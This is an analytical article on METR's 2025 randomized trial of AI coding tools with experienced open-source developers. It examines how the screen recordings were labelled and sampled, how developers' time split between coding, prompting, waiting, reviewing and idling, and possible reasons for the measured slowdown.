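# How AI tools changed the way developers spent their time in METR's 2025 screen recordings

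## The trial, and how its screen recordings were chosen and labelled

In a randomized trial in the first half of 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish a task when they could use AI tools than when they could not. Screen recordings of part of the work show that when AI was available, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting AI systems, waiting for them, reviewing their output and sitting idle.

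METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and dangers of AI systems, ran the trial and published it that July. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the trial with earlier experiments, most of which had found that AI speeds programmers up. Those experiments tended either to use artificial exercises or to count output, such as lines of code, which AI can increase without anyone getting more done. METR wanted to study real work with a measure that AI could not inflate, so it used the time developers needed for tasks they had defined before knowing whether AI would be available.

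### The experiment

Sixteen developers took part, all regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. The projects included the machine-learning library scikit-learn and the main compiler for the Haskell programming language. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, which gave them no reason to hurry. Becker (2025) discusses this concern in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* and saw nothing in the recordings to persuade him that developers had dawdled.

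Each developer listed tasks that the project needed anyway, mostly bugs to fix and features to add, and split the bigger ones into pieces of about two hours or less where possible. For each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and how long without. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the task was AI-allowed or AI-disallowed. One task concerned a function in the JavaScript library stdlib that splits text into sentences. The function treated every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer forecast an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The task was assigned to AI-disallowed, and the developer finished it in 24 minutes.

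METR randomized tasks rather than developers, so every developer worked under both conditions, and differences in skill between developers matter much less than they would if half the group had gone without AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, with AI allowed on 136 and disallowed on 110. Randomization did not determine which tasks developers listed, though. In remarks reproduced in the blog post *Study on AI Coding Tools* (2025), participant Ruben Bloom said he held back tasks that felt too important or too daunting to risk doing without AI. He also left out large, open-ended work, on which he thought AI might have helped more.

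On AI-allowed tasks, developers could use any AI tools they wanted, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in autocomplete, a chat panel and an agent mode, in which the AI searches the project, edits files and runs commands over many steps without constant input. METR supplied subscriptions and a short training session; 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. They mostly used it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were close to the most capable models available in February and March 2025, when most of the work took place. On AI-disallowed tasks, developers could use search engines but no generative AI, including autocomplete that runs on a language model.

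Developers reported how long they actively worked before opening a pull request, which is a proposed code change submitted to the project for review, and how long they spent on any further work that a colleague's review required. They did not count time spent waiting for the reviewer. Self-reported times may be inaccurate, but the recordings provide a check. When Becker and colleagues used the length of the recordings instead, they found a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the reported times on the same tasks.

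Across all 246 tasks, AI increased completion time by 19%. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of +2% to +39%, so the data are compatible with either a trivial or a severe slowdown, and only narrowly exclude no slowdown. Before the coin tosses, the developers' forecasts implied that AI would cut completion time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

The 19% slowdown is adjusted for task difficulty, using developers' forecasts as a proxy. Becker and colleagues fit the equation $\log T = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{AI} + \delta \log \hat{T} + \varepsilon$, where $T$ is the time a task took, $\mathrm{AI}$ is 1 for AI-allowed tasks and 0 for the others, and $\hat{T}$ is the developer's forecast of the time the task would take without AI. The slowdown is $e^{\beta} - 1$. The adjustment matters because the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI happened to be slightly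 harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106 for the others. The plain ratio of average times would have given a slowdown of 34%.

### How people labelled the recordings

The slowdown was surprising because developers could stop using the AI if they found it unhelpful. Joel Becker, who led the trial with Nate Rush, told the podcast host Patrick McKenzie in *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR* that the team at first disbelieved the incoming data and watched many hours of recordings to look for a fault in the experiment. METR also had people label the recordings systematically, a level of detail that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) hoped other studies would copy.

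The developers recorded their screens with Loom, a video service, and gave METR a link for each task. METR then paid people to label the videos. Labellers had to program well enough to understand what another person was doing by watching their screen, and they had to have used Cursor's AI features. Each labeller claimed the next video in a queue and took timestamped notes as it played, apparently at five times normal speed unless they slowed it down. For videos longer than 20 minutes, labellers were instructed to write their notes in 20-minute chunks to keep the timings accurate.

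On a second pass, the labeller gave each stretch of video a label from a list. If the developer was using AI, the labeller also recorded, in further columns, what the developer wanted from the AI (such as a bug fix or a search through the code), the model and the interface. Timings could be off by a few seconds, but METR asked labellers to avoid errors of 10 seconds or more, and it reports a resolution of about 10 seconds. Labellers who could not tell what was going on wrote "unknown" so that someone could come back to it.

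Becker and colleagues ended up with 27 fine-grained labels, which they group into eight activities:

| Activity | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|
| Writing code | Adding or editing code by hand |
| Testing and debugging | Running tests, reproducing a bug, stepping through code in a debugger |
| Reading and searching | Reading the task description, existing code or documentation |
| Git and environment | Creating a branch, committing changes, setting up the editor |
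| Prompting AI | Writing a prompt |
| Waiting on AI | Watching for the AI to finish its output |
| Reviewing AI output | Reading the AI's suggestions, cleaning up code it wrote |
| Idle and other | Stepping away from the computer, watching an unrelated video |

Git, in the fourth row, is the software that keeps track of changes to a project's code.

Programmers switch between reading and writing every few seconds, and under the labelling instructions most of these mixed stretches count as writing. A stretch is labelled as writing code if the developer writes for more than half of it, and reading gets its own label only if it lasts about 30 seconds or more. Quick glances at other parts of the code are therefore counted as coding time, both with AI and without.

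When a developer accepts an AI suggestion and then tidies it, such as by fixing the spacing or restructuring a few lines while keeping most of the code, the labeller marks this as cleaning AI code, which counts as reviewing. The same edits to code the developer had typed would count as writing code. Part of any drop in coding time on AI-allowed tasks therefore comes from the labelling rule, because some time spent editing code is counted as reviewing.

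The instructions also have no rule for choosing between the label for waiting on a generation and the label for unrelated activity when both apply. One participant, for example, said that he spent time on Twitter while the AI generated code.

Becker and colleagues report no measure of whether two labellers would mark the same video the same way. METR planned to check one submission in ten and pay a $250 bonus to labellers whose timings came close to its own hand-checked answers, but the paper does not give the outcome of those checks. The broad categories are probably reliable, since it is hard to mistake typing a prompt for running a test suite. Finer distinctions, such as whether a developer is thinking or has stepped away, depend on one person's interpretation of a still screen.

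The labellers could not be blind to AI use, because the AI's panel was visible on the screen. Several labels applied only to AI use, and labellers were instructed that it was very important to understand how developers interact with AI. They might therefore have been more likely to record a ten-second wait for a model than a ten-second wait for a compiler. There is no evidence that this happened, but there was also no check that would have caught it.

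### Which tasks the labels cover

The labellers completed 128 recordings, totalling 143 hours of video, or 29% of all the hours the developers worked. Before analysing them, Becker and colleagues removed tasks where they found cheating (AI use on an AI-disallowed task), tasks whose video was broken for more than 10% of its length, and tasks where the length of the recording and the developer's reported time differed by more than 20%. That left 84 hours of video in 74 valid labelled recordings, 44 of them from AI-allowed tasks and 30 from AI-disallowed ones. In about one in six of the AI-allowed recordings, the developer never prompted an AI model, so the AI-allowed averages include some work done much as it would have been without AI.

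Cheating explains very few of the rejected recordings. Becker and colleagues found three instances in 54 labelled AI-disallowed recordings, at least one of them apparently an accident. METR had already dropped one developer from the trial for widespread cheating. Nearly all the rejected recordings must have failed because of broken video or mismatched times. The filters seem to have removed similar shares of recordings from both conditions. If those 54 are all the AI-disallowed recordings among the 128, then 56% of AI-disallowed recordings and 59% of AI-allowed recordings passed.

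The mismatch filter probably left few tasks that needed a fair amount of rework after review among the valid recordings. Many developers did not record when they were only making small changes after a colleague's review. Someone who recorded an hour of work and then spent 20 minutes on such changes without recording would have reported 80 minutes, and the filter would have excluded the recording. Where tasks with a fair amount of rework do appear, some of that rework may be missing.

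A bigger distortion comes from the order of labelling. Because labelling is slow, METR started it early in the data collection, and it labelled shorter recordings first to get as many complete ones as it could. The 74 recordings total 84 hours, or about 68 minutes each, whereas the average task in the trial took 2.0 hours. The valid labelled recordings cover 30% of the tasks but only about 17% of the hours worked.

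The filters did not cause this gap of more than 50 minutes, because the full set of 128 averages 67 minutes. Unrecorded changes after review cannot explain much of the gap either, because work after review averaged 9 minutes on AI-disallowed tasks and 15 minutes on AI-allowed ones.

Choosing short recordings could bias the sample, because long tasks may differ from short ones in more than length. Completion time is also what the trial set out to measure. When an AI-allowed task goes badly, and the developer prompts, rejects the result, prompts again and finally writes the code by hand, the recording gets longer and is less likely to be chosen.

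Steve Newman (2025), in *Not So Fast*, reports in a footnote that many of the tasks with the largest slowdown are missing from the activity chart, in part because short videos cost less to label. He had early access to the study and put questions to its authors, so he was well placed to know, but he doesn't say how many tasks are missing. Nobody did the same task twice, so the slowdown on a single task can't be measured. He presumably means the AI-allowed tasks that exceeded their forecast times by the most.

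The activity figures over-represent AI-allowed tasks that ended fairly soon. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that both the preference for short recordings and the unrecorded changes may bias their estimates of how developers spent their time, but they do not estimate the size of the bias. Its direction for any one activity is hard to guess, because the long tasks that went badly might have involved more prompting and reviewing than the short ones, or more of the ordinary coding and debugging that developers do after giving up on the AI.

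METR calculated the 19% slowdown from the times developers reported for all 246 tasks. The calculation uses no activity labels, and anyone can repeat it with the public dataset. The account of where the time went depends on the 74 recordings, which some readers mistook for the whole study. One commenter under *Study on AI Coding Tools* accused METR of cherry-picking because the charts covered "44+30" tasks rather than the 246 it had announced. If anything, a sample that leaves out many of the worst overruns would make the slowdown look smaller.

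## How developers' time was divided with and without AI

When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time on two of the eight activities (writing code, and reading and searching) and a larger share on four (prompting, waiting, reviewing and idling). Becker and colleagues describe the idle share only as "somewhat higher". Their summary of these results does not mention the other two activities (testing and debugging, and Git and environment).

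In the 44 valid labelled recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. The text of METR's paper doesn't give percentages for the other six activities.

Waiting for AI took up 4% of developers' time, or less than two and a half minutes an hour. One developer said that the AI took a couple of minutes over larger refactorings, which restructure existing code, while another said he never waited more than about 20 seconds. If each wait lasted 20 seconds, 4% would be about seven waits an hour. Developers also wait for code to compile and for a project's automated checks to finish, with or without AI, but those waits are labeled separately and are not included in the 4%.

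Both percentages are averages that include recordings in which the developer never prompted a model. If those recordings contained no waiting or reviewing, and every recording counted equally, developers spent about 11% of their time reviewing and 5% waiting in the other recordings.

On AI-disallowed tasks, developers spend no time prompting AI, waiting for it or reviewing its output, provided they follow the rules. On AI-allowed tasks, reviewing and waiting took about 13% of their time, so the combined share of the other activities fell by about 13 percentage points, plus the share spent prompting. The idle share rose, so the entire drop came from coding, testing, reading and Git work.

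Developers used AI autocomplete on the vast majority of AI-allowed tasks, but accepting a suggestion takes only a second or two, which is too short for the labels to capture. Most of that use was presumably labeled "writing code", in which case that category includes some code that a language model completed on AI-allowed tasks.

Becker and colleagues also chart the share of time and the minutes spent under each of the 27 fine-grained labels, which distinguish, for example, writing tests from writing other code and reading documentation from reading code. They draw no conclusions from this breakdown in the text, which seems wise because 74 recordings leave little data for the rarer labels.

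### Why a smaller share can mean no saving

Shares must add up to 100%, so a new activity lowers the shares of the old ones even if developers spend as many minutes on them as before. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI, and the developer writes code for 30 of them. With AI the task takes 19% longer, or 119 minutes, and the developer still writes code for 30 minutes. Coding's share of the task falls from 30% to 25%, even though AI has saved no coding time.

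| Activity | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 30 minutes (30%) | 30 minutes (25%) |
| Reviewing AI output | None | 10.7 minutes (9%) |
| Waiting on AI | None | 4.8 minutes (4%) |
| Everything else, including prompting and idling | 70 minutes (70%) | 73.5 minutes (62%) |
| Whole task | 100 minutes | 119 minutes |

The 100-minute task and its 30 minutes of coding are hypothetical, but the 19%, 9% and 4% are METR's figures. If a task takes 19% longer, a developer spends less time on an activity only if its share of the total time falls by more than about a sixth.

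For an activity that grows, the distortion runs the other way. If idle time rose from 10% of the 100-minute task to 12% of the 119-minute one, the share would look barely different, but idle minutes would have risen from 10 to 14.3, an increase of 43%. (These percentages are also made up.)

The example combines figures from two different samples. The 19% comes from all 246 tasks and is adjusted for difficulty, while the shares come from the valid labelled recordings, which favour short tasks. Converting those shares into time requires the ratio of the average length of the AI-allowed labelled recordings to that of the AI-disallowed ones, which could be well above or below 1.19. Across all tasks, the unadjusted ratio was 1.34, and at that ratio coding could fall from 30% to 22% of the task without taking any less time. If the labelled recordings were about equally long in both conditions,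 any fall in an activity's share would mean that developers spent less time on it.

The chart shows average percentages. If Becker and colleagues calculated the percentages for each recording and then averaged them, a 20-minute recording counts as much as a two-hour one. For example, if two recordings of those lengths each include two minutes of waiting, the average share is 5.8%, but waiting takes up only 2.9% of the combined time. The 10.7 and 4.8 minutes in the table are therefore rough conversions and do not measure what happened on a typical task.

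Newman noticed the problem and corrected for it when he read the chart. He concluded that developers using AI saved a moderate amount of time on research and writing code, though less than the bars suggest. They spent roughly the same amount of time on testing and debugging, and on Git and environment, and considerably more time idle. He does not give the factor he used, and his wording suggests he estimated by eye. Becker and colleagues publish a separate chart of average minutes, which is better for checking his conclusions because it needs no conversion. Even those minutes may not isolate the effect of AI, since Becker and colleagues describe no adjustment for task difficulty in the activity figures.

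*Cursor makes developers less effective?*, from The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, lists testing with coding and research among the activities that took less time with AI. So does a report by the technology news site Ars Technica, quoted in *Study finds AI tools made open source software developers 19 percent slower*. If both relied on the chart of percentages, they and Newman could be describing the same bars, because a somewhat lower share of a longer task can amount to the same number of minutes. The confusion is understandable, since Becker and colleagues themselves write in that chart's caption that developers "spend less time actively coding".

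Newman's reading seems the most plausible of these, because only he allows for the longer tasks. It also helps explain why he calls the increase in idle time considerable, while Becker and colleagues call its share only "somewhat higher".

### What "idle" may include

Becker and colleagues define the idle category in two ways. In their methods, they call it "idling/doing other miscellaneous work", but in their results, they describe it as time when the screen recording shows no activity. A developer messaging a colleague would count as idle under the first definition but not the second.

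The labelling instructions have a group of miscellaneous labels that could feed into this category:

- "thinking", for a developer who is at the computer and appears to be working out what to do next
- "unrelated", for something like watching a YouTube video or changing the music
- "paused", for a developer who appears to have stepped away
- "communicating with teammates", such as asking a question on Slack
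- "broken", for a fault in the video

The paper does not specify which of these labels METR counted as idle. The list in the instructions is not a reliable guide to the final grouping, because it has 28 labels and two optional ones, the analysis has 27, and labellers could propose additions. "Paused" and "unrelated" fit the ordinary meaning of idle. "Thinking" matters most, because a developer who sits still while planning a change is working. If METR counted that time as idle, some of the increase in idle time could be planning.

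Developers may also plan while scrolling through code, which will probably be labeled as reading, or while looking at a half-written prompt, which may be labeled as prompting or thinking. Measured idle time therefore depends partly on whether developers keep scrolling or typing while they think.

Faulty video could also add to idle time, since Becker and colleagues do not explain how they handled broken stretches in the recordings they kept. But faults should be about as common with AI as without it, so they could inflate idle time in both conditions without creating a difference between them.

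Idle time overlaps with waiting, and some time that began as a wait for AI may be counted as "unrelated". The 4% is best read as the time developers visibly spent waiting for the AI. Models could have spent longer than that generating output.

Ars Technica calls this category "idle/overhead time", but The Pragmatic Engineer calls it "IDE overhead", probably a misreading of "idle/overhead". An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor such as Cursor, so "IDE overhead" would mean that developers lost time to the editor itself, perhaps by adjusting its settings. Becker and colleagues report no such finding, and they count editor setup in a separate category, Git and environment.

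### How certain the differences are

Becker and colleagues give no confidence intervals or significance tests for the activity differences in the text or captions. The comparison uses 44 recordings with AI allowed and 30 without, from a trial with 16 developers. Recordings by the same developer are not independent evidence. For example, a developer who habitually takes long pauses, and who happens to have more recordings with AI allowed, would raise the idle share for that group even if AI had no effect.

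The confidence interval for the slowdown was wide even with all 246 tasks, and with only 74 it would be nearly twice as wide, other things being equal. Shares of time may vary less from task to task than total time does, so this is only a rough guide to how noisy the activity figures are. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial lacks the statistical power to make many comparisons within subsets of the data, and they call their analysis of possible causes speculative.

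The combined share of time spent on other activities had to fall when developers could use AI, because only then did they spend time prompting it, waiting for it and reviewing its output. How that fall divides between coding, reading and testing is much less certain. The rise in idle time is also uncertain, since developers idled in both conditions and a few unusual recordings could produce a modest difference.

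### Checks on AI use and timing

The recordings also let METR check whether developers had followed their assignments. If developers had ignored AI when it was allowed, or used it when it was not, the trial would have compared two similar ways of working.

Developers prompted no model in 16.4% of the valid AI-allowed recordings. That percentage doesn't match a whole number of recordings out of 44, since seven would be 15.9% and eight would be 18.2%. Becker and colleagues may have used a slightly different set, but the discrepancy is too small to change the conclusion. The figure doesn't count autocomplete, so the share of recordings with no AI use at all is probably lower.

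Developers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 34% of the valid AI-allowed recordings, the same model in its "thinking" mode in 25%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 23%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o in 11%. These percentages and the 16.4% add up to more than 100%, so developers must have used more than one model in some recordings. In thinking mode, a model works through a problem at length before it answers, so the wait is generally longer. The 4% therefore depends on the mix of models developers used.

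Becker and colleagues estimated a cheating rate of about 6% from three cases in 54 AI-disallowed recordings. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 15%.

As Newman points out, unused AI and cheating could explain why a trial found no benefit from AI, but not why it found a slowdown. Both make the two conditions more alike, so they would normally pull the measured effect towards zero.

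Recording lengths and reported times showed nearly the same slowdown, 25% and 24%, so idle time on screen was probably either included in the reports or too short to make much difference. If developers had left idle time out of their reports, and it was longer with AI, the recordings would have shown a clearly larger slowdown than the reports did. This comparison would miss breaks during which developers had stopped recording, because that time would appear in neither figure.

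## Whether prompting, waiting and reviewing explain the slowdown

Newman gives the fullest account of where the extra time might have come from. Becker and colleagues gave him early access and thank him in the paper for reviewing their work closely, so he knew the trial well, but his account is not an independent check on theirs.

Newman thinks the biggest problem was that the AI's code generally fell short of the projects' high standards. A developer would prompt the AI, wait for the code, review it, discard it as fatally flawed and prompt again. Often the developer eventually gave up and wrote the code by hand. Such a task took roughly as long as it would have without AI, plus the time spent on the failed attempts.

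On his reading of the activity chart, prompting, waiting and reviewing cost more time than AI saved on research and coding.

### How often the AI's code fell short

Becker and colleagues found that developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs in Cursor. Newman gives a figure of 39%, which may come from an earlier draft of the paper that he mentions. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, a developer would need about 2.3 attempts on average for each accepted output, or 2.6 at 39%. In practice, developers sometimes reworded their prompts after a failure, which would change the odds, and sometimes they gave up.

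The time lost to a rejection varies widely. Newman notes that the figure includes autocomplete as well as agent mode. Ignoring an autocomplete suggestion takes a moment, but a developer who rejects an agent's changes to several files may lose all the time spent prompting, waiting and reading. The data also seem to count lines of code rather than attempts. If so, a few large rejections could outweigh many small successes. The labellers marked whether the developer kept each suggestion, so METR could in principle have added up the time spent on rejected code, but the paper doesn't give that total.

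Accepted code needed work too. In the exit survey, 75% of developers said they read every line of the AI code they used. All the developers said they had to modify it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes, such as deleting pieces or restructuring it. *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Nate Rush as saying that most participants spent a lot of time cleaning up even the output they found useful.

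Spending "a lot of time" on clean-up is hard to reconcile with a 9% share for reviewing, which is just over five minutes an hour. Some of the clean-up may be in other categories. Time spent running tests on AI code and looking for the bug is labeled testing and debugging, and a heavy rewrite could be labeled ordinary coding. Developers may also remember the clean-up as taking longer than it did, since they badly misjudged AI's effect on their overall speed.

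Participants' own accounts fit Newman's description well. One told METR that he had "wasted at least an hour" on a problem with AI before reverting everything and solving it himself. In *Using AI in the development of stdlib*, Burckhardt describes asking Cursor's agent to write two rules for the project's code style checker. It wrote one almost perfectly on the first attempt but repeatedly failed to fix a bug in the other. He kept prompting it, and later thought he should have thrown the code away sooner.

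Quentin Anthony, a participant who worked faster with AI, describes the same trap in an interview with Engineering Enablement. A developer who has spent 30 minutes failing to get usable code from a model is tempted to spend another 30. He recommends stopping after about 10 minutes.

The participant who maintains jsdom, a JavaScript imitation of a web browser, estimated an hour for a batch of tests that took him 4 hours and 20 minutes with AI. The agent did not follow conventions it could have copied from neighbouring files, so he kept having to check its work and refine his prompt. At best, it wrote three or four tests in a row that needed no changes, then went wrong again, and he restarted the session. Because the labelled recordings over-represent short tasks, the activity chart may miss some of the worst cases of the cycle Newman describes.

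### How much of the extra time each activity covers

In the earlier example, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI takes 119 with it, including 10.7 minutes of reviewing and 4.8 of waiting. Subtracting each of these shows how much of the extra 19 minutes it could cover:

| AI-allowed task | Length | Remaining slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| As it was | 119 minutes | 19% |
| Without waiting | About 114 minutes | 14% |
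| Without reviewing | About 108 minutes | 8% |
| Without either | About 103.5 minutes | 3.5% |

No single activity accounts for the whole 19-minute difference. Waiting accounts for about a quarter of it and reviewing for just over half. Prompting would have to take up 16% of developers' time, nearly twice as much as reviewing, to account for all of it.

The example assumes that AI saved no coding time. If Newman is right that it saved some, other activities must have added more than 19 minutes for the task to end up 19 minutes longer. For instance, if AI saved 10 minutes of coding and research, they must have added 29. Reviewing and waiting still account for 15.5 of those minutes, which leaves 13.5 for prompting, extra idling and anything else that grew, rather than the 3.5 left when AI saved no time.

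These figures also depend on the size of the slowdown, which is uncertain. At the low end of METR's confidence interval, the task takes 102 minutes, and reviewing and waiting take about 13 of them, over six times the extra 2 minutes. At the high end, the task takes 139 minutes, and reviewing and waiting take about 18, less than half of the extra 39. The table therefore doesn't show that reviewing and waiting caused four-fifths of the slowdown.

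Even an exact breakdown of developers' time would not show why the tasks took longer. METR randomized only whether developers could use AI, not how long they waited or how carefully they reviewed, so nobody knows how long the tasks would have taken if either had been different. A developer who skipped the review would probably spend some of the saved time later on debugging or responding to a colleague's objections. One who got instant answers might send more prompts. Becker and colleagues also expect a trade-off between speed and reliability, so a faster model could reduce waiting but leave developers with more to review.

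### What METR concluded about the causes

Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors that might have contributed to the slowdown. They judged that five probably did and that six probably did not, and they left the other ten open. Four of the 21 bear most directly on how developers spent their time:

| Factor | METR's verdict | Where the lost time would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Low reliability of AI output | Likely contributes | Prompting, waiting, reviewing and testing |
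| Over-optimism about AI | Likely contributes | Any activity that involves AI |
| Slow generation | Unclear | Waiting, and perhaps idling |
| Trading speed for ease | Unclear | Idling, or slower work of any kind |

Low reliability is the factor closest to Newman's explanation. The other three likely factors are that the developers knew their projects very well, that the projects were large and complex, and that much of the knowledge needed to change them was unwritten. These help explain why the output needed so much correction, or why AI had so little room to help. One developer described a line of code that had to be kept because of an odd case of backwards compatibility, which the team knew about but the model had no information about.

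Over-optimism explains why developers kept using AI when it slowed them down, since they believed it was making them faster. Anthony's explanation for this belief is that talking a problem through with an AI is more fun than struggling with a bug alone, so developers remember the enjoyment and overlook the time.

However, developers were no slower with AI on the tasks where they had expected it to save the most time. They seem to have recognised which tasks suited AI better than others but overestimated its benefit on most tasks. Some also used AI more than they normally would. By Newman's count, developers who described their use as normal completed only 70 of the 246 tasks. The others said they had been experimenting with AI or using it as much as possible. AI slowed the first group less, but Becker and colleagues list overuse among the factors whose effect is unclear. Burckhardt admits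 that he may have been overeager to use AI, partly because he wanted to learn Cursor.

Becker and colleagues call waiting time small but non-trivial, and only a minority of developers mentioned significant waits. Their greater caution about slow generation as a cause of the slowdown seems reasonable, because low reliability causes some of the waiting. If 56% of attempts failed and all waits were equally long, developers would have spent 56% of their waiting time on code they threw away. A more reliable model would have reduced both waiting and reviewing, even if it were no faster.

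Becker and colleagues strongly caution against relying on any single piece of evidence in this speculative analysis. Rush made the same point in a reply that Willison quotes, saying that because the result is surprising, readers tend to settle on the one factor that resonates with them. He guesses that many factors contributed. This criticism only partly applies to Newman's explanation, since the cycle he describes could result from several factors at once.

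When Willison first read the study, he favoured inexperience with AI tools as the explanation for the slowdown, because he thinks the tools take much longer to master than most people expect. If so, developers spent some of their prompting and reviewing time learning the tools. The trial offers little support for this, at least over the first few dozen hours of use. AI slowed down developers who had used Cursor before about as much as those who had not, and the slowdown stays similar when METR excludes up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks from each developer. Rush added that some earlier studies had found speedups among developers with similar or less experience of their tools.

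Longer practice could still matter. The Pragmatic Engineer highlights the one developer known at publication to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who worked much faster with AI. A second developer, whom AI had slowed down, later told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. Including both lowers the estimated speedup for experienced users from about 25% to roughly zero, but two developers are too few to show much about the effect of practice.

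Another objection is that developers took longer with AI because they did more work. They added 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, so perhaps they were reviewing larger and more thorough changes. That difference is not statistically significant, and AI code can be longer without doing more. Developers who said that AI had made their tasks grow also slowed down less than those who said it had not, which is the opposite of what we would expect if extra work explained the slowdown. METR told Newman that it had read the code and found little difference beyond a slight tendency towards more tests and comments.

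Burckhardt raises a different objection. He argues that recording the screen and tracking time for a single task locked developers into "supervision mode", in which they had to watch the agent instead of doing something else. He had to wait while the agent made no progress on his style rule. Becker and colleagues, however, say that developers could work as they normally would and sometimes had several tasks under way at once. Anthony felt that the trial represented his daily work and said he used AI about as much as usual. The recordings may have discouraged some developers from switching tasks during a wait, but METR did not require them to watch the agent.

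### Why idle time rose

The cycle of prompting AI and rejecting its output does not obviously explain why idle time increased, and Becker and colleagues do not offer another explanation. Their outline for the exit interviews included questions about waiting for AI and about changes in "idle or distracted time". They quote mixed answers about waiting but do not summarize the answers about idling.

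The simplest explanation is that developers get distracted while the AI works, like the one who spent the wait on Twitter. Ruben Bloom, a participant, has said that he would look at Facebook or X while a prompt was running and stay there for much longer than the AI needed. If a 30-second wait turns into a five-minute break, the labeller may record half a minute of waiting and four and a half minutes of unrelated activity. Slow generation could then account for far more lost time than the 4% recorded as waiting.

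Bloom said this was much less true of him during the trial, when he was more conscientious. The maintainer of jsdom said that being recorded kept him from switching tabs or getting distracted, because someone would be watching. Another participant reported never waiting more than about 20 seconds, which leaves less time to get distracted. Distraction therefore plausibly caused some of the idle time in the recordings, but it is probably a bigger problem in ordinary work.

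Newman suggests, as a guess, that waiting makes programmers lose their flow, the concentration that lets them keep the details of a problem in mind. Idle time is a poor measure of this effect. Someone who has lost track may stare at the screen, but may also reread the code or write the next few lines more slowly, which is labeled as reading or coding. Most of the time lost this way could therefore fall outside the idle category.

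Under both explanations, idle stretches should tend to follow prompts. METR could check this because the labellers' notes have timestamps, but Becker and colleagues don't report doing so.

If METR counted thinking as idle time, that would explain the increase only if developers did more of their thinking in front of a still screen when they used AI. They might do so when they stop to judge an unfamiliar approach that the AI has proposed. But one participant said that with AI he "didn't really think about some of the problems", which suggests that he thought less.

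Finally, developers may have worked at a more relaxed pace. In *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, Goedecke argues that AI makes coding less mentally demanding, so it is easier to do other things or zone out. He thinks this also explains why developers felt faster, because time passes more quickly when they are relaxed or doing small jobs while they wait. Newman suggests that some developers may have accepted a slower pace to save energy.

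The evidence that developers traded speed for ease is mixed. One participant said that working with AI "felt like less effort", but another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which Becker and colleagues take as a sign that it was valuable to them. But developers who wrongly believed that Cursor made them faster would also have kept using it. Becker and colleagues doubt that this mistake alone explains why so many continued, but they list the trade-off among the factors whose effect on the slowdown is unclear.

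The gap in idle time could also come partly from developers being unusually focused on the AI-disallowed tasks. Newman considers whether they worked extra hard on these tasks to outperform AI. He would expect that effort to fade as the novelty wore off over each developer's roughly 15 tasks, but the trial showed no such fading. This is evidence against a short burst of competitive effort, though developers could still have been more focused without AI throughout the trial. The jsdom maintainer recalled that on tasks without AI he simply sat down, started the recording and coded.

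Distraction and a relaxed pace have the most support of these explanations because participants described both from experience. However, only a few did so, and Bloom was mostly describing his habits outside the trial. METR asked developers to rate the effort each task required from 1 to 5, which might help separate the two explanations. Lower ratings on AI-allowed tasks than on AI-disallowed tasks of similar difficulty would support the relaxed pace. Becker and colleagues do not use those ratings when they discuss whether developers traded speed for ease.

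## How waiting changes when agents work unattended

Participants in the 2025 trial described waits of 20 seconds to a couple of minutes, too short to do much else. Agents now often run for longer. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, reports that the average agent turn lasts 6.3 minutes when the user asks for code and 3.5 minutes when the user wants code explained or tested.

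Six minutes is long enough to start another task. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft's research division who regularly run several agents at once. They typically started a second agent because they were waiting for the first. Eight usually had three sessions running. On average, participants estimated that they spent 45% of their coding time with several sessions in parallel, 49% with a single session and only 6% without AI. Long and colleagues deliberately recruited experienced users of parallel agents, so most developers probably work this way less often.

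When a developer runs several agents, the agents can also end up waiting for the developer. One interviewee with five or six sessions was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Others didn't notice that an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and the task made no progress until they did. A screen recording would not show this delay as waiting, because the developer would be busy with other work.

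### What counts as time on a task

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) divides the time an AI-assisted task takes into $P$ minutes of specifying the work, $L$ minutes of waiting and $V$ minutes of checking, plus any repairs. Because repairs only add time, a task that would take $H$ minutes without AI can be sped up by a factor of at most $H/(P+L+V)$.

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 5 minutes writing the prompt, the agent runs for 30 minutes, and the developer spends 15 minutes checking the result. The task is finished in 50 minutes, so measured by elapsed time the developer is at most twice as fast. But if they work on another task while the agent runs, this one takes only 20 minutes of their own time, and by that measure they could be up to five times as fast.

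This choice hardly mattered in the 2025 recordings, because waiting took only about 4% of the time, but it can change the result completely when agents run for a long time. The second figure also leaves out the time lost to switching between tasks. Long and colleagues' interviewees struggled to get back into a session after an interruption, and it isn't obvious which task that recovery time belongs to.

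### METR's second experiment

METR ran into this problem when it repeated its trial. The new experiment began in August 2025, and METR (2026) reported on it the following February. The experiment included 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. METR again randomized tasks, but by then many developers were using agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

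| Developers | Change in task time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning developers | -18% | -38% to +9% |
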